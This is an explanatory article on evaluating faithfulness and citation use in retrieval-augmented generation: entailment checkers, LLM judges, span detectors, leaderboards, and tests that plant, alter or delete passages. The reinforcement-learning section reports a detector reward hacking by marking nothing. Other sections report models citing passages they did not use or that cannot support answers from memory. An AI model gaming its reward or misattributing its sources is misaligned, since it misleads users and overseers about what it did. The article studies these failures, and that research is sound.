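A team that tracked only links and subject matter would see almost no change from extra searching and might wrongly conclude that it was harmless. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts when they combine many sources. A team choosing a model by working links would prefer GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.5, although Claude's citations supported its claims far more often.

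Using a check as a target makes this worse, because people and training methods then favor the easiest way to raise the score. Training on surface rewards increased citations without a matching improvement in answers, but a team can get a similar result by editing a prompt or selecting the best-scoring version of a model. More sophisticated scores can have the same weakness. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) examined six tools meant to measure whether a source supports a summary. They built the fragment "the document discusses" from word pairs common in high-scoring summaries, and also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document.

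Neither text adds a fact, yet on four of the six tools, such text alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding it to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. In one example, chosen to show a large effect, the score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Scores from GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers prompted to judge the summaries directly, barely changed.

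## How do semantic faithfulness checks work, and how far can they be trusted?

A *semantic faithfulness check* compares the meaning of an answer with the meaning of the retrieved passages. It should accept the paraphrase "The maker pays labour costs for a year", even though it shares few words with the pump passage, and reject answer B, even though it shares nearly all its words with the passage. Such checks catch many errors that surface-form checks miss. They also make mistakes, and even a perfect check would accept an answer that accurately repeats a false passage.

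### From an answer to a score

A full check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. A language model usually does this, and answer C becomes one claim about labour and one about shipping.
2. Make each claim readable on its own, so that "it lasts twelve months" becomes "labour cover on the Model K pump lasts twelve months". The opening phrase drops out here, because no passage can entail a statement about where the answer came from.
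3. Pair each claim with the retrieved passages, or only with the passage that its citation marker names.
4. Test whether the passages entail the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score, usually the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

| Answer | Supported claims | Score | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: twelve months' labour cover | 1 of 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B: two years' labour cover | 0 of 1 | 0 | No |
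| C: twelve months, and free shipping | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| D: same as A, but out of date | 1 of 1 | 1 | No |

D scores 1 because the outdated passage still supports it.

A high score also doesn't mean that the answer is useful. If a user asks about labour and the system replies that parts carry a two-year warranty, the reply scores 1 of 1. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for auditing language models, therefore shows the share of supported claims alongside separate scores for whether the answer addresses the question and whether the retrieved text is relevant to it. It also lists the unsupported claims. RT4CHART, a detector built by Yu and colleagues, labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. It would label Answer B contradicted and the free shipping claim baseless. For each entailed or contradicted claim, it also returns the relevant text from the context so that a person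 can check the verdict.

An average over claims can make answers seem safer than they are. If 98 per cent of a system's claims are supported and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has only a 67 per cent chance of containing no unsupported claims. Padding also raises the average. Adding eight more statements from the passage to Answer C would raise its score from 1/2 to 9/10, even though the unsupported claim about shipping would still be there.

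### Scoring the citations

A claim can have support somewhere in the context while its citation points to the wrong passage. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations, measures this in two ways. One is *citation recall*, which scores a sentence 1 if the passages it cites together entail it, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citation. The answer's recall is the average of its sentence scores.

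*Citation precision* measures the share of an answer's citations that help support its sentences. If a sentence's cited passages together do not entail it, each of its citations gets 0. If they do, a citation gets 0 only when its passage cannot support the sentence alone and the other cited passages still can. Every other citation gets 1, and the answer's precision is the average over all its citations.

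Suppose one passage gives the Model K's warranty on parts, a second gives its warranty on labour and a third describes its motor. The system writes "The Model K has two years' cover on parts and twelve months' on labour" and cites all three. Recall is 1, because the passages together support the sentence. Removing either of the first two would break that support, but removing the third would not, so precision is 2/3. If the system cited only the passage on parts, recall and precision would both be 0, even though that passage supports half the sentence.

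### Classifiers and LLM judges

The most important step is the test of entailment, which developers can run with several kinds of tool. An *entailment classifier* is a fairly small model that takes two texts and outputs a number. The best known in RAG is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. It was trained on answers labelled as hallucinated or correct, and a score of 0.8 means an estimated 80 per cent chance that the answer agrees with the context. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) gives an example in which the context is "I am in the United States", the response is "I am in California" and the score is 0.3. The context doesn't entail the response, even though the response would entail the context. Users often give HHEM the whole answer at once, which is quick but leaves them to find the faulty claim themselves.

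An LLM judge receives the passages, the question and the answer in a prompt and writes a verdict. A developer can use any language model for this without training it. Vectara argues that judges are slow and expensive and that using one language model to check another can create an "echo chamber". However, its own researchers have since turned to a judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues say they developed FaithJudge because of limitations in current detectors. FaithJudge gives a language model human-annotated examples of hallucinations before it judges a new answer.

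Judges that detect hallucination measure different things depending on their instructions. One judge in Sardana's comparison had to rate, from 1 to 5, its confidence that the response was "good and accurate". A judge with these instructions could give answer C full marks, since free shipping is real. Lynx, a language model that the company Patronus AI trained for this task, is instructed to test whether the document supports the answer. It has to fail any answer that adds information to the document or contradicts it, so it should reject C.

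Sardana compared five detectors on six collections of RAG answers. They were HHEM, Lynx, the plain judge, Prometheus 2, which is a judge trained on ratings of other models' responses, and the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM combines a language model's assessment of an answer with the probabilities the model assigns and the agreement among repeated answers. The plain judge and TLM used GPT-4o-mini. Sardana ranked the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

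| Collection | What the questions require | Most accurate detectors |
|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | Finding figures in company filings | TLM and the plain judge |
| FinQA | Combining figures from financial reports | TLM and the plain judge |
| PubmedQA | Reading medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Reading Covid-19 research | TLM, then Prometheus and the plain judge |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | TLM, then the plain judge |
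| ELI5 | Simplifying an explanation | Prometheus and TLM, neither very accurate |

HHEM was not among the leaders on any collection. But it was built to check whether passages support an answer, and the labels recorded whether the answer was correct, which is slightly different. Sardana left Lynx out of four of the collections because its developers had trained it on them. TLM's strong results need independent confirmation because its maker, Cleanlab, hosts the study's code. The safest finding is that accuracy varied greatly with the subject. The leading detectors were reliable on medical research, while some detectors did little better than guessing on other collections. A company checking answers about its own contracts would therefore have to test the detector on those contracts.

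### Marking the unsupported words

A *span detector* marks the words that lack support. In answer B, it should mark "two years" and leave the rest. Researchers grade it by comparing the characters it marks with those that human annotators marked:

precision = characters marked by both / characters marked by the detector

recall = characters marked by both / characters marked by the annotators

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

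If the annotators mark "two years" (nine characters with the space) and the detector marks "for two years" (13), precision is 9/13, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.82.

Two recent studies trained span detectors with reinforcement learning and tested them on RAGTruth, whose annotators had marked errors in this way. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RL4HS, which reasons step by step before it lists the unsupported text. *RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also requires the detector to quote the source at every step. The table gives averages over RAGTruth's three task types.

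| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, no special training | 39.7 | 25.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 71.2 | 42.2 |
| o3 | 43.2 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, imitating the annotations | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 61.3 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| RLSeek, 14B | 64.5 | 56.5 | 60.1 |

Even RLSeek missed over 40 per cent of the text that annotators had marked, and about a third of the text it marked was text they had accepted. It was much better at detecting whether an answer contained any error, with 84.8 per cent precision and 85.4 per cent recall. A developer can therefore rely on it more to flag answers for review than to highlight the faulty words for a reader.

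Training RL4HS led to reward hacking. The detector earned the full reward of 1 on a clean answer by marking nothing, but on a faulty answer its reward was the F1 score, so it had to find the right characters. It increasingly marked nothing, which kept precision high while recall fell. Reducing the reward for clean answers would not have helped, because GRPO's scaling would have cancelled out the change. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantage on clean answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, this raised recall from 47.3 to 51.2 per cent and lowered precision by two points.

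Huang and colleagues first examined the mistakes such detectors make. When a detector's marks overlapped with none of the annotated errors, its reasoning was about 20 percentage points more likely to contain no quotation from the source. In one example, a restaurant's description mentions takeaway and catering, but the source data has no entry for catering. A detector that doesn't quote the source judges both consistent with the data, while one that has to find the matching entries catches the error. Telling existing models to quote helped only slightly, raising GPT-5's F1 from 42.2 to 43.2. RLSeek's training also subtracts a penalty when a quotation is missing or departs from the source's wording. The penalty checks only the wording, so the detector still has to judge whether the quoted text supports the claim.

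The answers in RAGTruth came from 2023 models, and neither study used a leading 2026 model as a detector. Sardana warns that detectors trained on the mistakes of particular models may do worse when newer models make different ones. A judge that can run on any language model avoids that problem, though a new judge may have its own weaknesses.

### Where the checks fail

A check can go wrong at its first step, when a program splits the answer into claims. Suppose it splits answer B into "the Model K's warranty covers labour" and "the warranty lasts two years". The passage supports the first claim, and a lenient checker would accept the second because the warranty on parts does last two years. Answer B then scores 2 of 2 because the split removed its false claim, that the two-year term applies to labour. The program could lose the invented reconciliation in RAGTruth's Beatles example in the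 same way if it kept only the divorce and the premiere.

Splitting can also cause a checker to reject a claim that the source supports. For example, if an answer says that new users can extend a trial once they have verified their identity, and the splitting program drops the condition, the source will not support the claim that remains. The source passages may need to be split just as carefully. "Labour is covered for twelve months" doesn't name a product, so if a chunk starts with that sentence, a strict checker would find no support for a claim about the Model K. No published work appears to measure how often splitting errors change the verdict on RAG answers.

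When the context is long, a program can test each claim against one passage at a time and keep the highest score, so that the checker handles only short texts. This fails when the support for a claim is spread across passages. For example, the free-trial extension that Yu and colleagues describe follows only from three sentences together. If those sentences were in separate passages, no single passage would entail the claim. The program would also accept a claim that one passage supports and another contradicts. Answer D would still pass if the context included both the old and new warranty terms for the pump.

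With all the passages in one prompt, the checker can combine them and detect contradictions, but it has more text to search. Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer articles when it used HHEM to grade summaries. Models may make more mistakes summarizing long articles, HHEM may make more mistakes grading their summaries, or both. Separating these explanations would require human labels for summaries of articles of different lengths.

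Answers that require a calculation are harder to check. One FinQA question concerns the yearly interest on $329.897 million of debt at 6.2 per cent. To confirm the correct answer of about $20.5 million, a checker has to identify the right amount and rate and multiply them, because it cannot simply search for a matching number. On DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic, Sardana found that only TLM and the plain judge appeared very useful.

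Changing a few words can make an answer as wrong as changing a number. One ELI5 answer says the bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into plant food live on the roots of "plants like corn and wheat". The context says they live on legumes, which corn and wheat are not. The rest of the answer follows the context closely, so a checker that scores the whole text could easily overlook the error. Developers can test for this weakness by editing claims. For example, a checker that accepts "twelve months" should also accept "a year" and reject "two years".

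The human labels used to train and grade detectors also contain errors. Sardana left out parts of one public test collection after finding widespread mistakes in their annotations. RAGTruth's original annotators also missed many errors, and when a detector flags one of these, it is counted as a false positive, which lowers the detector's measured precision. This may explain part of GPT-5's low precision on RAGTruth, where it marked far more text than the annotators did, but people would have to review the extra marks to find out how much.

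### Detectors that do not need the context

Some detectors examine the activity inside the language model instead of comparing texts. *LUMINA*, for example, estimates how much a model draws on the supplied context and how much on its internal knowledge. Others pass a finished answer through a model, record the model's internal activity, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell supported answers from hallucinated ones.

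A probe could score well without learning to detect whether the context supports the answer. False answers in a test set may differ from correct ones in style or length, particularly if a language model wrote the false answers and people wrote the correct ones. To test for this, Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, recorded the model's activity when it received the question, context and answer, then only the question and answer, and then only the answer. A probe that detects support should fail when the model receives only the answer, because there is nothing to compare the answer with.

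Probes given only the answer did nearly as well as probes given the full input on false answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for the purpose. On PHANTOM, a collection of questions about long financial documents, a probe given the full input scored 0.97 on AUPRC, a measure that combines precision and recall. The answer alone accounted for 80.6 per cent of the improvement over guessing. If half the answers were false, guessing would score 0.5 and the answer alone about 0.88. The context also helped, so the probe was not relying entirely on the answer.

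Magata and Shimomura replaced the answers with meaningless strings or shuffled the labels. The results indicated that the signal came from the answers' natural wording, not from a fault in the test. The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA, which has no retrieved documents and where people wrote both the true and the false answers.

In the pump example, "Labour is covered for twelve months" is supported if the passage gives the term as twelve months, but not if it gives six. A probe that depends only on the answer must score both cases the same. Developers can run a similar test on any detector, including an LLM judge, by replacing the passage with an unrelated one. If the scores hardly change, the detector is not measuring support.

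### What a warning is worth

A detector's accuracy on a test set isn't enough to predict what share of its warnings will be right in use, because that also depends on the *base rate*, the share of answers that contain an unsupported claim. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers contain one, and a detector catches 80 per cent of these but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 900. It flags 80 answers correctly and 90 wrongly, so fewer than half of its warnings are right.

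| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an unsupported claim | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fully supported | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 flags, 80 are right, or 47 per cent. An engineer who reads that the detector "catches 80 per cent of hallucinations" might expect most of its warnings to be correct, but more than half are false alarms. If b is the base rate, s the share of bad answers caught and f the share of good answers wrongly flagged, the proportion of correct warnings is:

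Pr(bad | flagged) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

As a RAG system produces fewer bad answers, a larger share of its detector's warnings will be false alarms, even if the detector itself hasn't changed. With the same detector, 84 per cent of warnings would be right if 40 per cent of answers were bad, but only 14 per cent would be right if 2 per cent of answers were bad.

The same adjustment applies to published results. If 43 per cent of the answers used to test RLSeek contained a marked error, as in RAGTruth overall, its precision and recall would imply that it wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of clean answers. If only 10 per cent of answers contained an error, its precision would fall from 85 to about 45 per cent.

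The detector in the example is still useful. Reading the 170 flagged answers would uncover 80 of the 100 that contain an unsupported claim, whereas reading 170 at random would uncover about 17. Of the answers that pass, 2.4 per cent contain an unsupported claim, compared with 10 per cent of all answers. But automatically blocking every flagged answer would withhold 90 good ones, and the 20 bad ones that pass would reach users with any attribution phrase intact.

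A second check on the flagged answers can reduce false alarms, but it also lets more bad answers through. If it had the same accuracy as the first check and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm the warnings on 64 bad answers and 9 good ones. About 88 per cent of the confirmed warnings would then be right, but 36 bad answers would get through instead of 20. Two language models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

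### Why leaderboards disagree

Leaderboards that rank models by grounding use the same kinds of checker. The detector in the example would report a rate of 17 per cent for a model whose true rate was 10 per cent, because it raises 170 flags per 1,000 answers. It would report 11.4 per cent for a model whose true rate was 2 per cent. The first model's true rate is five times the second's, but its reported rate would be only about one and a half times as high.

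For its leaderboard, Vectara has each model summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the text supplied, and counts a summary as hallucinated if HHEM scores it below 0.5. Refusals do not count against a model, though a separate column shows how often it answered. When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent. Vectara instructs the models not to introduce their summaries, so these rates are for text without an opening attribution phrase.

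Google's FACTS Grounding instead uses LLM judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used several, to limit the bias of any one of them. The judges first decide whether a response meets the user's request, so that a model cannot score well by giving short, safe replies, and then whether the supplied document supports it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with improved judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9, GPT-5 with 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1 per cent and o3 scored 36.2.

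Models that answered more questions correctly from memory were not necessarily better at grounding their answers in the documents they were given. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4 per cent of the memory questions correctly, compared with 63.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did worse on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost matched GPT-5 on grounding, although it answered only 30.7 per cent of the memory questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.8 per cent. A team that chose a model for a RAG system by its overall FACTS score would pick Gemini 3 Pro over a model that was better at grounding, the task more relevant to RAG.

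The size of the problem depends heavily on the test. Three of these models also appear in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025):

| Model | Failed on FACTS Grounding | Hallucination rate according to FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 6.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | 6.26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 11.94% |

Both tests put GPT-4.1 last, but its failure rate is more than four times as high on FACTS. The tasks and judges differ, and a response can fail on FACTS for not meeting the request. A hallucination rate of 7 per cent, for example, therefore means little without the name of the test.

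The judges' errors also limit how far these checks can be trusted. For a separate FACTS test on questions about images, Cheng and colleagues compared their automated judge with human annotators. The judge found 78.3 per cent of the contradictions that the annotators had identified, and people agreed with 63.4 per cent of the contradictions it reported. These figures may not apply to FACTS Grounding, which checks responses against documents. All three sets of grounding results date from 2025 and include none of the leading models of October 2026.

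## Did the model use the source it cites?

A semantic faithfulness check can't show whether answer A about the pump came from the passage or from the model's memory. To find out, researchers change the model's input or examine its internal activity.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

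1. The cited document is one of those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally affected the claim.

*Citation correctness*, which citation recall and precision measure, concerns only support. *Citation faithfulness* also requires the causal effect.

The claim is the whole assertion, even if the model attaches its citation to a single word such as "tallest". An earlier version of the definition, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), applied the conditions to the cited words instead.

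Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with a question about the capital of Germany. Document 1 says that the capital is Berlin, and Document 2 says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that reads the answer in Document 1 and cites it has given a faithful citation. Another model might answer from what it already knows, then look for a document that agrees and also cite Document 1. Attaching a plausible source afterwards in this way is called *post-rationalization*. Both models write "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]", and both citations are correct. Post-rationalization is visible only when it produces a wrong citation, for example if the model cites Document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin".

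The researchers derive two tests from the definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. They ran only the second test because they thought the first would require a better understanding of how models reach their answers.

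### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on 1,444 questions from real users. For each question, they gave it five short Wikipedia passages. They then took words for which the model had cited a source, added them to a different passage and asked the question again.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the answer, "Carl Weathers", to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where it made no sense. Command R+ gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage alongside its two original sources.

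| Where the researchers planted the words | Tests | Original statement reappeared | Model cited the planted passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages cover only cases where the original statement reappeared. The researchers discarded the rest because a changed answer might have been based on different evidence.

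A relevant planted passage could also have already contained the claim, and citing it would then be correct. To check this, the researchers gave the model only the planted passage. The model reproduced the statement in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to about 40 per cent when it had one or all of the original sources. Most planted passages therefore probably lacked the claim, but the check is rough, because the model usually didn't reproduce the statement even from the original sources.

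The paper's abstract says that up to 57 per cent of citations lack citation faithfulness, which overstates the test result. The model cited 57 per cent of the planted passages in the condition with the highest rate. The test did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalized. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) overstates the result further by saying that 57 per cent of citations in current systems are attached to answers that the models generated from memory.

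### A reproduction with a control

A model might have cited some of the planted passages without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured this by running the same prompt with and without the planted words and subtracting:

effect = Pr(cites the passage | words planted) − Pr(cites the passage | no words planted)

They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. A program took the four consecutive words with the most characters from each sentence and added them to another passage, which in the main test was one the answer had not cited. The program then found the matching sentence in the new answer and checked whether that sentence cited the altered passage.

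In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The control rate has to be zero for passages that the answer had not cited. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model gives the original answer again because it always chose its most likely next token. The effect was 14.0 per cent on Natural Questions (52 of 371 claims), 9.1 per cent on QAMPARI (29 of 319), 14.8 per cent on HAGRID (64 of 433) and 2.9 per cent on questions from RAGTruth (25 of 864). The first three collections use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell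 which of these differences explains its lower rate.

Inserting a random passage changes the prompt even before anyone plants words in it, so the test needed a measured control. Without planted words, the base model and three models trained from it cited the random passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the answer already cited, so if any citation to the passage counts, the model cited all of them without planting. After planting, it cited 79 to 90 per cent, which would suggest widespread post-rationalization without the control but is a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence the words came from, the control rate was almost zero and the effect was 10.6 to 19.7 per cent. Only RAGTruth, which had the lowest figure,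 had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

This objection doesn't invalidate the 55 per cent that Wallat and colleagues found for such passages, because they counted citations for the original statement. But they did not run the prompts without the planted words, so their figure may include some citations the model would have made anyway.

The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement and cited about three on average, so it could cite a planted passage alongside the original source. Qwen had one citation per sentence, so it could cite the planted passage only in place of the original source. Khan and Bhuyan also kept the cases in which the planted words did not reappear. Keeping those cases explains only part of the gap, because 273 citations out of all 702 tests with relevant passages would still be 39 per cent. The studies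 also used different models, mostly different questions and a different method of choosing words.

### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers teaches it to cite more faithfully. They looked at three search agents, which are models trained to issue their own searches before answering: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Developers trained all three from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The reward was based on comparing the final answer with a known correct one, and R-Search also earned credit for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on citations.

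The table shows the planting effect for the original model and each agent's difference from it in percentage points. A negative difference means planted words attracted fewer citations after training.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
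| RAGTruth | 2.9% | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

No agent was significantly better than the original model, and only R-Search on RAGTruth was significantly worse (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 4.8 points).

The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, an improvement that large would halve the effect, so the study could have missed a smaller but useful gain. On RAGTruth, the original rate was 2.9 per cent, so the effect could not fall by seven points.

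Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but it put the agents in an unfamiliar situation. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the original model. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own searches.

### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. But the model's first answer about the Joker cited the article on Heath Ledger, and it may well have found the name there. The test showed that copying a few words elsewhere would change the citation, which doesn't mean the first citation was unfaithful.

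Planting also does not show that an answer came from memory. The original source stays in the prompt, so the model could take the answer from there and then choose a citation by matching words. That would still be a poor way to cite, but the model would not be ignoring the documents.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might be following its instructions when it cites the planted one, since that passage now contains words from the claim. The Batman summary, for example, already mentioned the Joker, so a generous reader might take it as partial support once "Heath Ledger plays the" was added at the end. The researchers did not check by hand how often this explanation fits, so planting reliably measures only how easily a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage.

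### Changing the fact in the passage

Testing whether an answer came from memory requires changing the information in the passage. If the pump passage said nine months and the model still answered "twelve months", the answer could not have come from that passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this kind of test on six open models. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted an answer with the false value as coming from the passages and one with the original value as coming from memory.

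The share from memory ranged from 1.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 15.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it tended to rise with model size, reaching 13.3 per cent at 14 billion parameters. If that trend continued, frontier models would rely on memory more often, but nobody has tested this.

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters included citations in 89 to 100 per cent of their answers from memory, about as often as in their answers from the passages. The citations in the answers from memory could not support those answers, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage.

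How often a model keeps the date it learned in training depends on how far off the altered date is, so no single rate describes a model. The 14-billion-parameter model kept the learned date in 8.5 per cent of cases when the altered one was 2 to 5 years off, and in 17.6 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. Distrusting a date that is more than a century off seems sensible. In about a quarter of its cases, the same model gave both the altered date and the learned one, with a warning that the source appeared to be wrong. An early version of the experiment left the original values in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

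The test also creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory that an ordinary prompt may not contain. When the two agree, either could be enough to produce the answer, so the source the model follows after the passage is altered may not be the one it used before.

Abbas and colleagues also report that an entailment classifier could not distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages. They say this was inevitable because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This explanation holds for unaltered passages, which support both kinds of answer. But in their experiment, none of the 35 passages that Qwen2.5 7B cited for answers from memory contained the value it gave. A sound check should have rejected all 35, yet the classifier gave these answers a higher average score than the answers based on the passages. This is stronger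 evidence of a problem with the classifier than of a limit to checking support.

### Deleting a passage

Deletion is simpler, since nobody has to invent a false fact. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the usual measure of a passage's effect on a claim:

effect = Pr(claim | passage present) − Pr(claim | passage removed)

Suppose a model answers "twelve months" with probability 0.95 when it has the pump passage and 0.30 when it does not. Deleting the passage has an effect of 0.65, so the passage clearly mattered. If a second passage repeats the warranty terms, deleting the first might lower the probability only to 0.94, an effect of 0.01, even if the model took the answer from it. The effect would also be small if the model had strongly memorized the fact. A large effect is therefore good evidence that the model relied on the passage, but a small effect can occur whether or not it did.

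Abbas and colleagues measured how well deleting passages separated the two kinds of answer in their altered prompts. Deleting one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the model's probabilities at the exact word in dispute, with and without all the passages, gave 0.79 on average. They still considered this too inaccurate to act on, because it detects what the model knew, which may differ from what it used.

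Deleting passages can also make too many of them look influential. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) describe a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One of the cited sources had only a weak influence on the answer, while seven uncited ones appeared to change it. However, their score counts any change in wording or citations. They also normally set the threshold at each question's median score, so about half the passages count as influential even if all the effects are small. They did not run deletions across their full set of 7,405 questions, so the example doesn't show how common the pattern is.

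In a search with several steps, a document can also affect the answer without being a suitable source for it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted each document that a search agent had read and replayed the rest of the search. It scored each document by whether deleting it made the final answer worse, made the next query find less of the needed evidence, or made the agent take more turns. Across 23,322 observations, this score had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a static measure of each document's usefulness. A page that only helps the agent decide what to search for next may be essential to the result, but a reader who opened it would not find the claim there.

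### Tracing words inside the model

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes MIRAGE, a two-step method that checks the model's calculations for signs that the answer relied on the retrieved documents, instead of editing the documents and generating a new answer.

First, MIRAGE finds the words in the answer that depend on the context. For each token i, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the retrieved passages:

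m_i = KL(P_i with passages ‖ P_i without passages)

KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model gives "twelve" a probability of 0.9 with the pump passage and 0.5 without it, and gives "two" the remaining probability in each case. The divergence is 0.37, using natural logarithms. For a word such as "is", which the model would probably write with or without the passage, the divergence would be close to zero. In one version, MIRAGE keeps the tokens that score at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.

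Second, it traces each of these tokens to a passage. It finds the word the model would have produced without the context, then calculates how sensitive the choice between that word and the one in the answer is to each token in the passages. It then cites the passages that contain the most influential tokens. In the pump example, "twelve" in the answer should trace back to "twelve" in the sentence about labour.

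On questions in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators in 79.0 to 86.7 per cent of cases on average, depending on its settings. An entailment classifier working on machine translations reached 84.2 per cent. The annotators had judged whether a document supported the answer, so the comparison shows that MIRAGE produces sensible citations but not that it correctly detects which documents the model used.

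In one example, a user asked how a library book's bar code sets off an alarm, and the model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. It cited a document explaining that a code can stop a siren that has already gone off. An entailment classifier accepted the citation, while MIRAGE found no document that the model had used for the sentence. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the model could have used the document and garbled it, as it may have done with answer B about the pump.

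van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B decides to add a citation at all. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to open a citation bracket or end the sentence.

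The model's decision to cite the document depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The researchers suggest that the model may choose its citations by a separate process that runs alongside answering, which would help explain why planted words attract citations. But they tested only one model, with one short document at a time, and did not trace how it produced the answer, so they could not establish that the processes are separate.

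### Frontier models

The leading commercial developers do not publish their models' weights, so outside researchers cannot run MIRAGE on those models. Researchers could still plant, alter or delete passages, but as of October 2026 no published test of this kind appears to cover a frontier model. The audit of 14 models by Onweller and colleagues checks whether cited pages support claims, not whether the models relied on those pages.

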